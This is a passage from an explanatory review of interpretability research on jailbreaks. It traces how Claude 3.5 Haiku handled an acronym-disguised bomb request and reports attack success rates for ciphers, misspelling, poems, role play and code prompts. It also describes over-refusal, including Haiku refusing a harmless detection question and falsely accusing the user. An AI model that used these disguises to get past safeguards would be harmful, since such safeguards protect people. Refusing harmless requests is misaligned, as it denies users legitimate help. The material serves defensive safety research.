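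The model therefore has to join a verb and a noun before it refuses. In another of the researchers' examples, it has to join two nouns in the same way. Haiku will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but refuses to write one for the two together, since mixing them produces a toxic gas. When the researchers switched off the features for that danger, the model complied. When they switched off the more general harmful-request features instead, the model still represented the danger, but this no longer led it to refuse, and it wrote something closer to a public safety notice.

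Lindsey and colleagues also found that, across prompts, features for particular harms, such as blackmail or assassination, feed into broader harmful-request features. The specific features are active mostly in ordinary text of the kind used in pretraining, while the broader ones are active mostly in conversations between a user and an assistant. When the team built feature sets from pretraining text alone, they found very few refusal features. This suggests that the model learns about many separate harms in pretraining, and that later training connects them to a general category of harmful requests, which then triggers refusal.

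If so, refusal depends on the right concept becoming active first. A disguise could prevent a refusal while leaving all the trained connections intact, if the model does not form the concept of making a bomb in time. This would make the coverage argument more concrete, since training would teach the model what to do with a concept but some inputs would fail to activate it.

### The word in initials

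The acronym prompt asked Haiku to join the initials and then explain how to make the thing they spelled, without reasoning first. Haiku began its response with the hidden word, which makes it look as though the model understood the request and decided to answer anyway.

The attribution graph suggests instead that each of the four cover words activates features that promote its own initial in its own place. For "Ten Uncles Like Iced Peaches", one set of features would promote words beginning with t, another would promote words with u in second place, and so on. These features act on the output in parallel, and the word that fits them best becomes the most likely output. Some features cover two letters, such as an opening "bo", but they still concern spelling. Lindsey and colleagues found no point at which the model combined the letters into a representation of a bomb. They conclude that it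 has no internal representation of the word until it has written it, and so cannot recognize the harmful request before then.

Haiku's spelling mistakes support this. It almost always got the first three letters right, but had roughly a 10% chance of adding letters or getting the ending wrong. A model that already represented the word "bomb" would probably not misspell it so often, but we would expect occasional errors if separate features each promote one letter. One group of features for a "b" later in the word did not help the correct output at all, which fits the errors at the end.

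The features that normally lead to refusal were also nearly inactive when the reply began. In this model, harmful-request features often fire on the line breaks between the user's message and the assistant's answer. Two such features fired there on the acronym prompt at only about 2% of their level for the plain request. A third feature, often related to refusal but less specific, reached 30%.

It is less clear why the model does not combine the letters internally, since models routinely join word fragments. Most of the joining described earlier happens in the first layers and involves fragments that are next to each other in the text. With initials, the model has to extract each letter from a whole word with its own meaning. In the harmless example from Ameisen and colleagues, features for the full "DAG" appeared only from the thirteenth of 18 layers onwards, and they served to promote an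 output. Even if something similar happened in Haiku, assembling the word that late might leave too few layers to activate the features for bombs, then bomb-making, then refusal. Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence that models can fail two-step factual questions because they reach the second step too late in their layers, but they did not test whether this explains the acronym case.

A model can therefore fail to decode an acronym prompt until it writes the words out, as with some other disguises, even though the rule for acronyms is far simpler than a cipher.

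### After the model has written the word

After Haiku wrote "bomb", the word was in its input like any other and no longer needed decoding, but Haiku still did not refuse. The most likely next token, with a probability of 87%, began the instructions.

Two features related to harmful requests or refusal responded to the written word, but only at about 30% and 10% of their highest levels on the plain request. Features for explosives and for a request for instructions were active, but the features for making a bomb were not. According to the graphs, the next few words came mainly from copying the prompt and following ordinary grammar, with no strong path towards refusal.

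A graph normally shows only active features, so it can't directly explain why something failed to happen. Lindsey and colleagues therefore compared the acronym prompt's graph with the graph for the plain request, in which "make" and "bomb" are combined before the model replies. In the acronym case, the verb was in the user's message and the noun was in the model's reply, so attention would have had to bring information about the request to the position of the new word. The researchers suggest that this didn't happen, and that the model represented bombs and a how-to request separately but not a request to make a bomb.

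The researchers tested this by artificially activating features at the point where the word was written. When they activated a "make a bomb" feature, harmful-request features became active, the probability of "I" as the next token rose to 85%, and the model refused immediately. When they instead activated features that respond to the word "bomb" more generally, the probability of a refusal rose from almost nothing to only 6%. None of the strengths they tried made refusal the most likely outcome, although the model sometimes refused before the end of the sentence.

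This comparison is the best evidence for the explanation because it changes what the model represents without changing the prompt. Strength alone can't account for the difference, because the researchers set the "make a bomb" feature to ten times the level it reached later in the same reply, while in the published example they raised the general bomb feature by a factor of 50. Ten times is still a lot, so the result shows that the feature can cause a refusal, but not that its normal level would have been enough. The intervention also worked only when the researchers let the attention pattern change in response, so part of the effect must depend on changes in attention, which the graphs do not explain.

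### Refusal at the end of the sentence

Haiku then restated the task in its own words, which put the verb and the noun together in its reply. At that point, the features that represent making a bomb reached about 80% of the level they reach when a user asks openly, but the chance that the model would stop and refuse was only about 5%.

The chance of refusal depended heavily on details that should not matter. When the researchers replaced one of the four cover words with another with the same initial, Haiku was highly likely to refuse at this point, even though the hidden word and the request were unchanged.

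One word further on, about 30% of the possible continuations still avoided giving any specific information. Lindsey and colleagues examined the plausible next tokens at each position after that and found that the model was more than 99% likely to continue in the same way until the end of the sentence or clause.

When the sentence ended, Haiku refused. The most likely next word was "However", at 59%. In the graph, harmful-request features combine with features that mark the start of a new sentence to promote this word. A competing group of refusal features suppresses "However" and promotes "I", which would open a direct refusal.

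To check the role of the sentence boundary, the researchers switched off the new-sentence features. With attention held fixed, the model still refused, but directly. The probability of "However" fell to 7% and that of "I" rose to 81%. When attention could also change, the refusal disappeared, and the model continued its instructions with 98% probability. The new-sentence features therefore seem necessary for the refusal, mostly because they change what the model attends to. Their arrow to "However" in the graph explains the wording of the refusal better than the refusal itself.

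A simpler test, which needs no access to the model's internals, gave a consistent result. The jailbreak became somewhat more effective when the reply contained no sentence breaks.

Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), attributes the delay to a tension between grammatical coherence and safety. Features that keep a sentence grammatical and consistent are almost always useful, but here they kept the model going with an answer that other features had already marked as harmful. The summary places the refusal after the end of the sentence, where it came in the published example. However, the probabilities in the paper show that Haiku could have stopped earlier, and with a slightly different prompt it usually did.

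The acronym prompt seems to have involved both failures that Wei and colleagues described, with mismatched generalisation at the start of the reply and competing objectives after the model had recognised the harm. Lindsey and colleagues make the connection to mismatched generalisation themselves, and they compare the second failure to attacks that supply the opening words of the model's answer. Here the model supplied those words itself by decoding the word in its answer.

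Two reasonable judges could also disagree about whether a reply like this counts as a successful attack, because it contains both some harmful content and an explicit refusal.

### The word in separate letters

Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey originally expected a word spelled out in four spaced capitals to push the model some way towards compliance, though not as far as the initials did. Instead, Haiku seemed to refuse the spelled-out request more often than the plain one, as they reported in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025). They say that further tests of the model's behaviour confirmed this, but they give no rates, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the post's contents like preliminary results at a lab meeting.

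The graph shows that the model joined the letters before it replied. The joined letters activated features for bombs and weapons, which fed into harmful-request features and then into the output "I". This agrees with what Yang and colleagues found for text split into single letters, so the mechanism that normally joins word fragments may also handle spaced letters.

But Chen and Lindsey found no features in the graph specifically about making a bomb, even though the explanation of the acronym case depends on them. The word "make" only weakly influenced one early harmful-request feature, which suggested that changing the verb would hardly change the reply. They replaced "make" with "detect", which turns the request into a reasonable safety question, and Haiku still refused. Its reply opened with the same sentence, which wrongly implied that the user had asked about creating explosives.

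They then compared the different forms of the word.

| How "bomb" appears | Asked how to make one | Asked how to detect one |
|---|---|---|
| Plain word | Refused | Answered |
| Initials of other words | Answered in part, then refused | Answered |
| Separate letters | Refused | Refused |

Haiku also refused a plain question about detecting a bomb when only the word "bomb" was spelled out, with no instruction to join the letters. So the spacing itself seems to have caused the refusal, rather than the unusual structure of the longer prompt. Haiku could tell a dangerous question from a harmless one when the word was written normally, but it refused both when the letters were spaced. This made it look safer on harmful requests but less useful on harmless ones. A test that used only harmful requests would have missed the over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests.

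The false accusation in the reply comes from the word "creating". Chen and Lindsey found that the model produced this word from two things, the concept of a bomb and the requirement to name something it would refuse to do. When they strongly suppressed the features for saying "bomb", activity in the features for saying "making" fell to 1% of its original level. The model then finished its sentence by declining to identify or detect particular people or groups, which Haiku also refuses to do. When they suppressed the refusal features instead, the features for "making" became inactive and the sentence went on to mention bomb detection, which accurately described the question.

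The model had begun a mistaken refusal, and completed it with a plausible object because the sentence grammatically required one. Grammar had also led the model further into compliance in the acronym reply. The first words of an answer seem to strongly affect whether the rest complies or refuses.

The graph doesn't explain why Haiku refused. One bomb feature promotes several harmful-request features, but it can't be the whole cause, because it fires more strongly on the plain question about detecting bombs, which Haiku answers. When Chen and Lindsey set that feature aside and traced back from the earliest harmful-request features, they mostly reached error nodes.

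They guess that spelled-out words resemble jailbreaks that Haiku saw in training and learned to refuse. They did not test this, and they point out that the graph has no feature for obscured text feeding into the harmful-request features, which would have been direct evidence. But the guess fits the behaviour of Claude v1.3, which failed even the harmless unicorn question inside a popular role-play jailbreak. In both cases, a Claude model apparently reacted to the form of a familiar attack, and its response depended too little on what the user wanted.

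If the guess is right, the difference between initials and spaced letters comes partly from training and partly from how the model reads. Spaced letters give the model the word early and may also look suspicious in themselves, while initials do neither. The experiments can't separate these two influences. A further test could use a disguise whose letters the model joins into a word internally but which never appeared in an attack during training, and check whether the model still refuses harmless questions written that way.

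### How reliable are the labels and the graphs?

This account depends on the names researchers give to features. In the same April post, Chen and Lindsey warn that some of the published text examples make features look narrower than they are. One feature in the "bomb" group, which those examples suggest is about making bombs, also fires on usernames, computer code and the bomb emoji. It fired more strongly on a question about the slang meaning of "bomb" than on a question about how to make a bomb. The team chose its labels using a different, more varied set of texts, so this doesn't overturn the main result. But it makes the forced-activation test more important, because that test measures a feature's effect on the output, regardless of its name.

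Error nodes are a particular problem for disguised text. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request for malicious software, written with scrambled letters and irregular capitals, that Haiku refused. Refusal features were active just before the reply, but almost every node on the disguised words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace the refusal's source. They suggest that the features represent such text poorly because it is unlike the text used to build them. If that is generally true, the method will tend to work on mild disguises and fail on the strangest ones, where, by the coverage argument, the gap should be largest. The acronym prompt may have been traceable partly because its cover words were ordinary English.

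Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases come from those successes. They present the cases as proof that a mechanism exists in one model on certain prompts, and they warn that other jailbreaks may work differently. The jailbreak study rests on a handful of related prompts, all about the same word. In March 2025, a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words, which makes it hard to study long reasoning or large samples.

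### Evidence from other models

Other researchers can now run this kind of analysis themselves. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced a public version for open models. An August 2025 review by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, with contributors from several organisations, reports that groups had rebuilt the method for small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. They reproduced many of the original findings, though the behaviours they studied were often simpler than Haiku's. The review compares a graph to a record of one run of a program, not a description of the program itself. A graph can show how a model handled one acronym, but researchers would have to compare many graphs to learn how it handles acronyms in general.

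Features like these cause refusal in other models too. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues searched Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B for sets of features whose removal turns a refusal into compliance. They started from a refusal direction, a single direction in a model's activity that affects whether it refuses. Their interventions show that the features they found also affect refusal.

Researchers agree less about what a jailbreak does to these mechanisms. *JailbreakLens* (2024) compared seven jailbreak strategies on five models and found that jailbreaks strengthen the components that favour an affirmative answer and weaken those that produce a refusal. This would fit the start of Haiku's reply, when the refusal features were almost inactive. It fits the middle of the reply less well, because the features for making a bomb were strongly active by then and the model still kept answering.

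More recently, in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) used attribution graphs directly to study 30 jailbreak prompts on Llama 2 7B Chat, a model from 2023. Four of the prompts succeeded. They compared each jailbreak prompt's graph with that of a harmless prompt. Success was related to how much the strongest paths through the graph changed (a correlation of 0.46), but not to how many features the attack suppressed. For each successful attack, they removed the three features that seemed most important, but this never restored a refusal. They take this to mean that the weakness is spread over many pathways, not confined to a few features.

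That conclusion seems to conflict with the Haiku study, in which activating one feature was enough to produce a refusal. But removing features that appear to drive an attack does not supply a missing concept, which was the proposed problem in Haiku. The studies also used different comparisons. Lindsey and colleagues compared the disguised request with the same request in plain words, which shows what a refusal normally looks like. Wagle and colleagues used harmless prompts, such as a request to explain photosynthesis. Refusal features should be mostly inactive on such prompts, so an attack has little to suppress, and in 23 of the 30 pairs their measure of suppression was zero. The correlation is also fragile because there were only four successes. Their attacks included role play and abrupt changes of subject, but none of the types they list involved spelling or acronyms.

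The method in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) more closely resembles the forced-activation test on Haiku. For each successful jailbreak of a Gemma, Llama or Qwen chat model, it looks for the smallest set of interpretable internal changes that would make the model refuse. The premise is that different jailbreaks may strengthen or weaken different concepts, and that a strategy that works for one kind of harm may fail for another. If so, an explanation based on "make" and "bomb" may not extend even to acronyms for other dangerous things, particularly where the noun alone triggers a refusal.

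Attention is the part of the Haiku account that most needs independent support, because the researchers inferred its role without tracing it. *ASGuard* (2025) provides some related evidence from a jailbreak that changes the tense of a request. In four open models, it located attention heads, the units that move information between positions, that make the models vulnerable to this jailbreak. Adjusting the influence of those heads in Llama 3.1 8B, together with further training, lowered the attack's success rate from 42% to 8%. This shows that attention can determine whether a model refuses a request it has no trouble understanding, which is similar to what Lindsey and colleagues proposed for the moment after Haiku wrote the word. It doesn't test how models decode initials, because a request in another tense is fully readable.

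None of these studies traced an acronym prompt or a spelled-out word in another model, so the detailed account is still based on Haiku. By 2026, Neuronpedia, a website that hosts features and graphs for open models, offered circuit tracing that includes attention. Researchers could use it to check directly whether a model that has just written out a hidden word fails to connect that word with the verb in the user's request.

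## Is the harm missed, or recognised without causing a refusal?

A model may answer a disguised harmful request because it never represents the request as harmful, or it may recognise the harm and answer anyway. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have done both in its reply to the acronym prompt, first missing the harm and then continuing after recognising it. Fixing the first failure requires better recognition of harm, while fixing the second requires a stronger link between recognition and refusal. Refusal rates look the same in both cases, so researchers check the model's internal activity for signs that it recognised the harm.

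### Measuring along a direction

We can treat a model's activity at one token in one layer as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers average this activity over a set of harmful prompts, do the same for harmless prompts, and subtract:

r = m(harmful) − m(harmless)

The result, r, is the direction from the typical harmless prompt to the typical harmful one. Researchers score a new prompt by measuring how far the activity it produces in the model lies along r.

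In an invented two-dimensional example, harmful prompts average (5, 3) and harmless prompts average (1, 0). Then r = (4, 3), which has length 5. A new prompt with activity (2, 1) scores (2 × 4 + 1 × 3) / 5 = 2.2. The same calculation gives 0.8 for the harmless average and 5.8 for the harmful average, so the new prompt is only 28% of the way from harmless to harmful. If it were a disguised dangerous request, this would suggest that the model had mostly missed the harm. Some studies instead use the cosine of the angle between the activity and r, which ignores the size of the activity.

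Researchers can also use r to change what a model does. Adding r to the harmless average gives (5, 3), the harmful average. Subtracting the part of a prompt's activity that lies along r makes its score zero.

The score's accuracy depends on the two sets of prompts. If the harmful prompts are also longer or more dramatic, r will partly measure length or drama. Because the harmful prompts are also the ones a model refuses, the subtraction alone can't separate harm from refusal.

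### A refusal direction and a harmfulness direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) identified the refusal direction in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, a study of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Using 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, they computed candidates for r in each layer at the formatting tokens that chat software inserts between the user's message and the assistant's answer. For each model, they kept the candidate that best controlled refusal without otherwise changing the model's behaviour much. Removing this direction made the models far less likely to refuse harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

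*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that the same subtraction gives a different direction depending on where in the prompt the activity is measured. As *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the formatting tokens after the user's instruction give the refusal direction, and the last token of the instruction gives a direction that tracks whether the model recognises harm. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises the causal tests as showing that harmfulness and refusal are separable mechanisms, and that a model can still represent a request as harmful under a jailbreak that suppresses its refusal.

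Scoring a prompt on separate harmfulness and refusal directions can help distinguish the two explanations. If the model misses the harm, the prompt should score low on harmfulness. If the model recognises the harm but doesn't refuse, the prompt should score high on harmfulness and low on refusal.

### Role play, rewriting and code

Chua and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, computing both directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. For Llama, they compared successful jailbreaks at layer 27, because the directions are most alike around layer 12 and diverge in the late layers.

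| Prompt | Harmfulness | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | High | High |
| Harmless request | Low | Low |
| Role play | High | Low |
| Request reworded by another model | Low | High |
| Request recast as code | Low | Low |

The role-play results are consistent with the model recognising harm without refusing. Requests recast as code were close to harmless prompts along both directions, as expected if the model misses the harm.

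With reworded requests, the model answered even though the refusal direction was active. Chua and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks succeed by suppressing one direction or the other before the answer begins, but something else must also affect the decision in these cases.

Chua and colleagues then computed a second pair of directions from the first 32 tokens of the model's answers. The signals along both directions were strong during answers to role-play and reworded requests, much as in harmful answers to plain requests. They were weaker in answers to code prompts but still differed from those in harmless answers. The models therefore seem to represent harmful content while they produce it, even when they did not detect it in the prompt, but the signals come too late to stop the answer. However, the study scored each kind of prompt at the token where its signal peaked, so the signals may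 be much weaker in the rest of the answer.

### Training the two directions to rise together

HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, is also a training method based on these findings. For each harmful training prompt, the model pays a penalty of

max(0, t − cos_harm) + max(0, t − cos_refusal)

where the cosines measure how closely its activity matches each direction and t is a target. The penalty reaches zero only when both cosines reach the target. For harmless prompts, any positive cosine is penalised. Similar penalties apply to the model's activity during its answer, so that harm it recognises late can still lead to refusal. Other parts of the training teach explicit refusals and keep answers to harmless prompts close to those of the original model.

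The table gives attack success rates before and after this training.

| Kind of jailbreak | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded by another model | 47% → 6% | 75% → 14% |
| Persuasion | 66% → 1% | 73% → 4% |
| Nested fiction | 25% → 1% | 64% → 1% |
| Recast as code | 35% → 29% | 42% → 34% |
| Average | 43% → 9% | 63% → 13% |

On XSTest, refusals of harmless requests fell from 11% to 4% for Llama and from 9% to 3% for Qwen, and scores on ordinary tasks hardly changed, so the improvement didn't come from refusing everything.

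The method helped less with code, the disguise most like a cipher, than the averages suggest. Adding a standard form of preference training cut the success rate of code prompts on Llama to 6%, but refusals of a second set of harmless requests rose from 7% to 20%. The method worked better on the larger Llama 3.1 70B, where the success rate of code prompts fell from 69% to 24%, but that is still far higher than for the other jailbreaks, which succeeded less than 1% of the time.

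Chua and colleagues say that training can only strengthen an existing harm signal, and that code prompts produce almost none. Their formula doesn't quite support this, because a penalty on a cosine has its largest gradient when the cosine is zero. A simpler explanation is that the model was trained on a general set of harmful requests, and what it learned carried over to jailbreaks it already represented as partly harmful. This would be another case of the coverage problem. Chua and colleagues also suggest including obfuscated prompts when computing the directions, which fits this explanation.

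### Features that should be active but are not

A low harmfulness score doesn't show why the signal is low. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, point out that a feature can be inactive because the prompt contains nothing that activates it or because other active features suppress it. Attribution graphs can't distinguish these two cases.

Swain and Dutta studied five Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with about 86,000 prompts each. They used a quick statistical filter to select 50 candidate features per model, then scored each feature by multiplying three measures: how strongly the input pushes it to activate, how strongly other features suppress it, and how often switching it off turns a refusal into a harmful answer. Between 78% and 100% of the candidates reversed at least one refusal when switched off. Reversing one refusal is weak evidence that a feature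 matters, but the strongest features clearly do, and one in Gemma 3 4B reversed 82.5% of the refusals tested.

They then took requests that three chat models had refused and had another model reword each one until it succeeded, keeping the underlying request the same. Of the 30 features they list, ten per model, 20 became less active, and suppression had risen for 19 of those 20. In Qwen3 8B, suppression of the two highest-scoring features more than tripled, and their activity fell by 55% and 60%.

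The rise in suppression could have been a side effect of the new wording, so Swain and Dutta also strengthened only the suppressing features, without changing the prompt. When they raised these features to eight times their normal strength, the safety features' activity fell by 42% on average and 29% of refusals became harmful answers. Doing the same to random features reversed 5% of refusals. Suppression can therefore cause compliance, at least at unusually high strength, but the reworded prompts may also have given the safety features less to respond to.

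These results suggest that a model can partly recognise harm. Part of the model responds to the evidence of harm, but features for something else, such as fiction, cancel that response before it becomes a recognisable signal. Restoring a single safety feature rarely brought the refusal back, which suggests that refusal depends on many such features.

### Alarming words and harmful meanings

The finding that refusal follows harm more than vocabulary comes from a July 2026 test in which Kwon sorted existing prompts by whether they were harmful and whether they contained alarming keywords, fixing the keyword list before looking at any results. Each group had 120 prompts. The harm score comes from a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity, and runs from 0 to 1. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 1.5B:

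| Prompts | Refused | Harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with alarming words | 100% | 0.98 |
| Harmful, without them | 100% | 0.98 |
| Harmless, alarming | 59% | 0.23 |
| Harmless, not alarming | 8% | 0.04 |

The model recognised harm without the listed words. But if a model refuses every harmful prompt, the test can't show whether alarming words make refusal more likely, so Kwon repeated it on SmolLM2 1.7B, which refuses less often. SmolLM2 refused 66% of harmful prompts with alarming words and 59% of those without, so the words have a small effect on harmful requests. The larger effect on harmless requests is less certain, because the two harmless groups came from different datasets and may differ in other ways.

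All of these prompts state the harmful aim in plain English, though. A request about insider trading, for example, contains none of the listed keywords but still names the crime. The test shows that a model doesn't need particular keywords when the other words make the meaning obvious. It is weaker evidence about requests whose only revealing word is misspelt or enciphered.

Poems hide the meaning more thoroughly. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,197 harmful prose prompts with 1,200 poetic versions. Qwen3 14B, with its reasoning mode off, gave unsafe answers to 10% of the prose and 47% of the poems.

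To find out why the poems evaded refusal, the researchers added or removed poetic devices in 30 poem-and-prose pairs. Removing the rhyme from successful poems led to refusals in 5 of 30 cases, and adding rhyme to refused prose produced unsafe answers in 7 of 30. But in those seven, the rhyme had required replacing a typically forbidden word. When they tested vocabulary directly, moving harmful terms from the prose into the poems changed whether the answers were safe, while swapping neutral words did not. They conclude that poems evade refusal through both their irregular style and their lack of typically harmful vocabulary.

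This seems to give words more weight than Kwon's test does. The difference may arise because Kwon's prompts remained direct requests, whereas a metaphor removes the usual word and also makes the concept harder to infer. Sorokoletova and colleagues can't tell which of these effects matters more, because restoring a harmful term reverses both.

The study also measured the model's attention patterns as it answered. A classifier using these patterns could tell poetry from prose with 98.5% accuracy, but could tell safe from unsafe answers with only about 66% accuracy among poems and 67% among prose. So the model processes poetry differently, but that difference does little to predict whether it will refuse. The study didn't measure a harmfulness direction, and a strong harm signal could exist elsewhere in the model.

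### Why a readable direction may not be used

A probe can find information that plays no part in the model's decision. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, describes four models in which probes identified politically sensitive prompts with 94% to 99% accuracy. Qwen 2.5 7B responded to those prompts with propaganda in 94% of cases, while GLM-4 9B gave accurate answers in 88%. Representing a topic's sensitivity therefore didn't determine how the models responded. Probes can also mislead by fitting chance patterns in the data. Frank found that even probes trained on arbitrary labels could reach 100% accuracy, and that only testing on topics left out of the training revealed the problem.

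Changing the model's internal activity and seeing whether its behaviour changes gives stronger evidence, but this needs careful controls. Kwon used a jailbreak that forces the opening of the model's answer, which cut refusals in Qwen 2.5 1.5B from 100% to 3%. The forced opening comes after the prompt, so it can't alter the harm signal the model has already computed there. To restore refusals, Kwon replaced the model's internal state at the start of the answer with an average state from harmful prompts. Refusals returned to 100%, but a state from harmless prompts had the same effect, so the intervention had only disrupted the jailbreak.

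A direction that detects harm very well can still be a poor way to control refusal. Adding only the harmfulness direction during the answer restored 48% of refusals, compared with 14% for random directions of the same size, so its effect was real but limited. Adding it to the prompt as well restored 58%, but the model then also refused 40% of harmless requests.

Kwon also looked for a direction that represents the decision whether to refuse, using a weaker version of the attack under which the model refused only some harmful prompts. In pairs of one refused and one answered prompt, the best single direction ranked the two correctly 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe using all the activity was correct about 85% of the time. Adding a single decision direction did not restore refusals. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found different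 directions for 11 kinds of refusal, although adding any of them had much the same effect on behaviour. The single direction that Arditi and colleagues found can control refusal, but it is a simplified account of how a model normally decides.

Suppressing refusal also doesn't guarantee a harmful answer. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026), two combinations of jailbreak components had refusal rates of about 24%, but one produced harmful answers 51% of the time and the other 66%.

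### Evidence from ciphers and altered spelling

Most of these studies did not test ciphers, altered spelling or acronyms. Swain and Dutta used rewordings, Sorokoletova and colleagues used poems, and Kwon's keyword test used ordinary English. The model can read all of these directly and only has to interpret them. Chua and colleagues' code prompts come closer, because the model has to recover the request from an unusual form. The general point that a harm signal can be missing from the prompt and appear during the answer applies best to encoded requests. The finding that role play leaves harmfulness intact probably does not apply to text the model must first decode.

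*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) tested altered spelling on Vicuna 13B, an older open model. Requests with the vowels removed, or with digits in place of letters, scored low on harmfulness, but fewer than one in five succeeded. The model may often have failed to understand them, which would explain the low scores. The study did not test Base64 or ROT13. Kwon ran an exploratory test with Base64, Morse code and reversed text, which the small models could not decode, and the harm signal collapsed there too.

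Frank's study, the most direct test of a cipher, used a letter substitution that the models had to learn from examples in the prompt. With the cipher, the signal that normally precedes a refusal fell by 66% in Qwen3 8B, 88% in Phi-4-mini and 70% in Gemma 2 2B. The Qwen prompts were about political censorship in China, while the other two models were given harmful requests.

Frank also found an attention head in each model that helps start a refusal. In Phi-4-mini this head is in layer 13, where enciphered requests looked harmless. The signal rose above the harmless level only in layers 24 to 29, too late to affect that head. When Frank copied the head's activity from the plain version of each request into the enciphered one, Phi-4-mini refused 58 of 120 requests, according to an automated check, compared with none before. The same test produced no refusals in Qwen, but Qwen had refused only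 nine of the 120 plain prompts.

This looks as if the model recognises the harm before it writes anything, but too late in its layers to cause a refusal. But the models mostly treated the enciphered text as a puzzle to decode, so they may not have understood the request yet. Frank notes that the late signal could reflect cipher processing rather than the harmful meaning.

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) taught Llama 3.1 8B to read five ciphers. Before the training, probes for dangerous biology requests ranked a harmful request above a harmless one 57% to 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. After the training, the same probes detected the harm reliably without being retrained. Li and colleagues had taught the similar Llama 3 8B a cipher using harmless examples, and it then answered 40% of harmful requests. Together, these results suggest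 that a model fluent in a cipher can represent the harm in a request and still fail to refuse. This is an inference, because neither study measured both in the same model.

However, *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) found that a probe trained only on plain text had limited success with unfamiliar ciphers, and that each additional family of ciphers in its training helped. It also found that harm was readable along many directions, with little loss of accuracy across the first 100. A model could therefore represent the harm in an enciphered request along directions that a plain-text probe does not measure. The probe would then give a low score, and the model would appear to have missed the harm.

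## How often do encoded requests get past refusal?

Most published work measures only how often models answer disguised harmful requests, not whether the model missed the harm or recognised it and answered anyway. In recent tests, large commercial models have given few harmful answers to requests in simple encodings, but many more when the whole request was rewritten. The evidence for this difference is stronger than the evidence for any particular rate. Published figures range from under 1% to 100%, partly because the models and disguises differ and partly because researchers count successful attempts differently.

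### The record from 2023 and 2024

The best-known early figures, apart from the Base64 results of Wei and colleagues, come from CipherChat, a method for holding a whole conversation with a model in cipher. *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (2023) reported that GPT-4 gave unsafe replies 70.9% of the time in English under a variant called SelfCipher. Despite its name, SelfCipher keeps the conversation in ordinary language, so the figure isn't really a rate for enciphered text. ArtPrompt, an attack from 2024, could also get past refusal by drawing the revealing word as a picture made of keyboard characters.

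*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) allows a fairer comparison because it presents the same requests in many forms. The researchers wrote or collected 440 unsafe requests, ten in each of 44 categories, and altered each in 20 ways, including misspelling, four encodings and several styles of persuasion. They ran all the versions on eight models. The categories include unqualified legal advice as well as serious crimes, so models fulfil a fair number of the requests even in plain text.

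GPT-4o fulfilled 30% of the plain requests. It fulfilled 46% of requests in a Caesar cipher (a shift cipher like ROT13), 42% when number codes replaced the characters, 10% in Morse code and none in Atbash. The other seven models fulfilled at most 5% of the requests in any of the four encodings.

Those rates are low mostly because the models failed to read the requests. Xie and colleagues found that the models often produced nonsense, which their benchmark counts as refusal. Mistral 7B is the clearest case, since it fulfilled 67% of the requests in plain English but no more than 2% in any encoding.

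### Altered spelling

Misspelling had a small and uneven effect on the same eight models. The change in the share of requests fulfilled ranged from a two-point drop to a twelve-point rise. Later tests of altered spelling are hard to interpret because they rarely include the same request spelled correctly.

Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, tested DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o in August and September 2025. In one test, Schwarz sent each model the same request for a fraudulent email 100 times, with the key word misspelt. DeepSeek wrote the email in 77 trials, Gemini in 97 and GPT-4o in 99. Schwarz gives no figures for the correctly spelled request, so the models might have written the email without the misspelling. Because the test repeated a single prompt, its results don't show how often other requests would succeed.

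In another test, Schwarz asked the models to analyse harmless code whose comments contained instructions in leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits. All three models decoded the instructions in all 100 trials, and none acted on them. However, the prompt asked only for analysis, so a model could avoid acting on the instructions without refusing anything.

How models treat an encoded instruction seems to depend a good deal on the surrounding task. Schwarz also hid a harmless instruction in Base64, and the models decoded it in at least 99 of 100 trials. When the prompt presented the string as a riddle, DeepSeek went beyond decoding in 35 trials, GPT-4o in 24 and Gemini in 8. When the prompt asked for code analysis, none did so in 300 trials. The encoding was the same in both conditions, so the difference must come from how the models interpreted the task.

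A smaller comparison, *Evaluating Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Modern Large Language Models* (Perel, 2025), made 40 attempts each on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, using a mixture of leetspeak, Base64 and other obfuscation. None worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but some worked on GPT-4o mini. This is weak evidence because the models themselves wrote the attacks and the paper scores a failed attack as 0 in one place and 1 in another.

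### Base64 and classical ciphers

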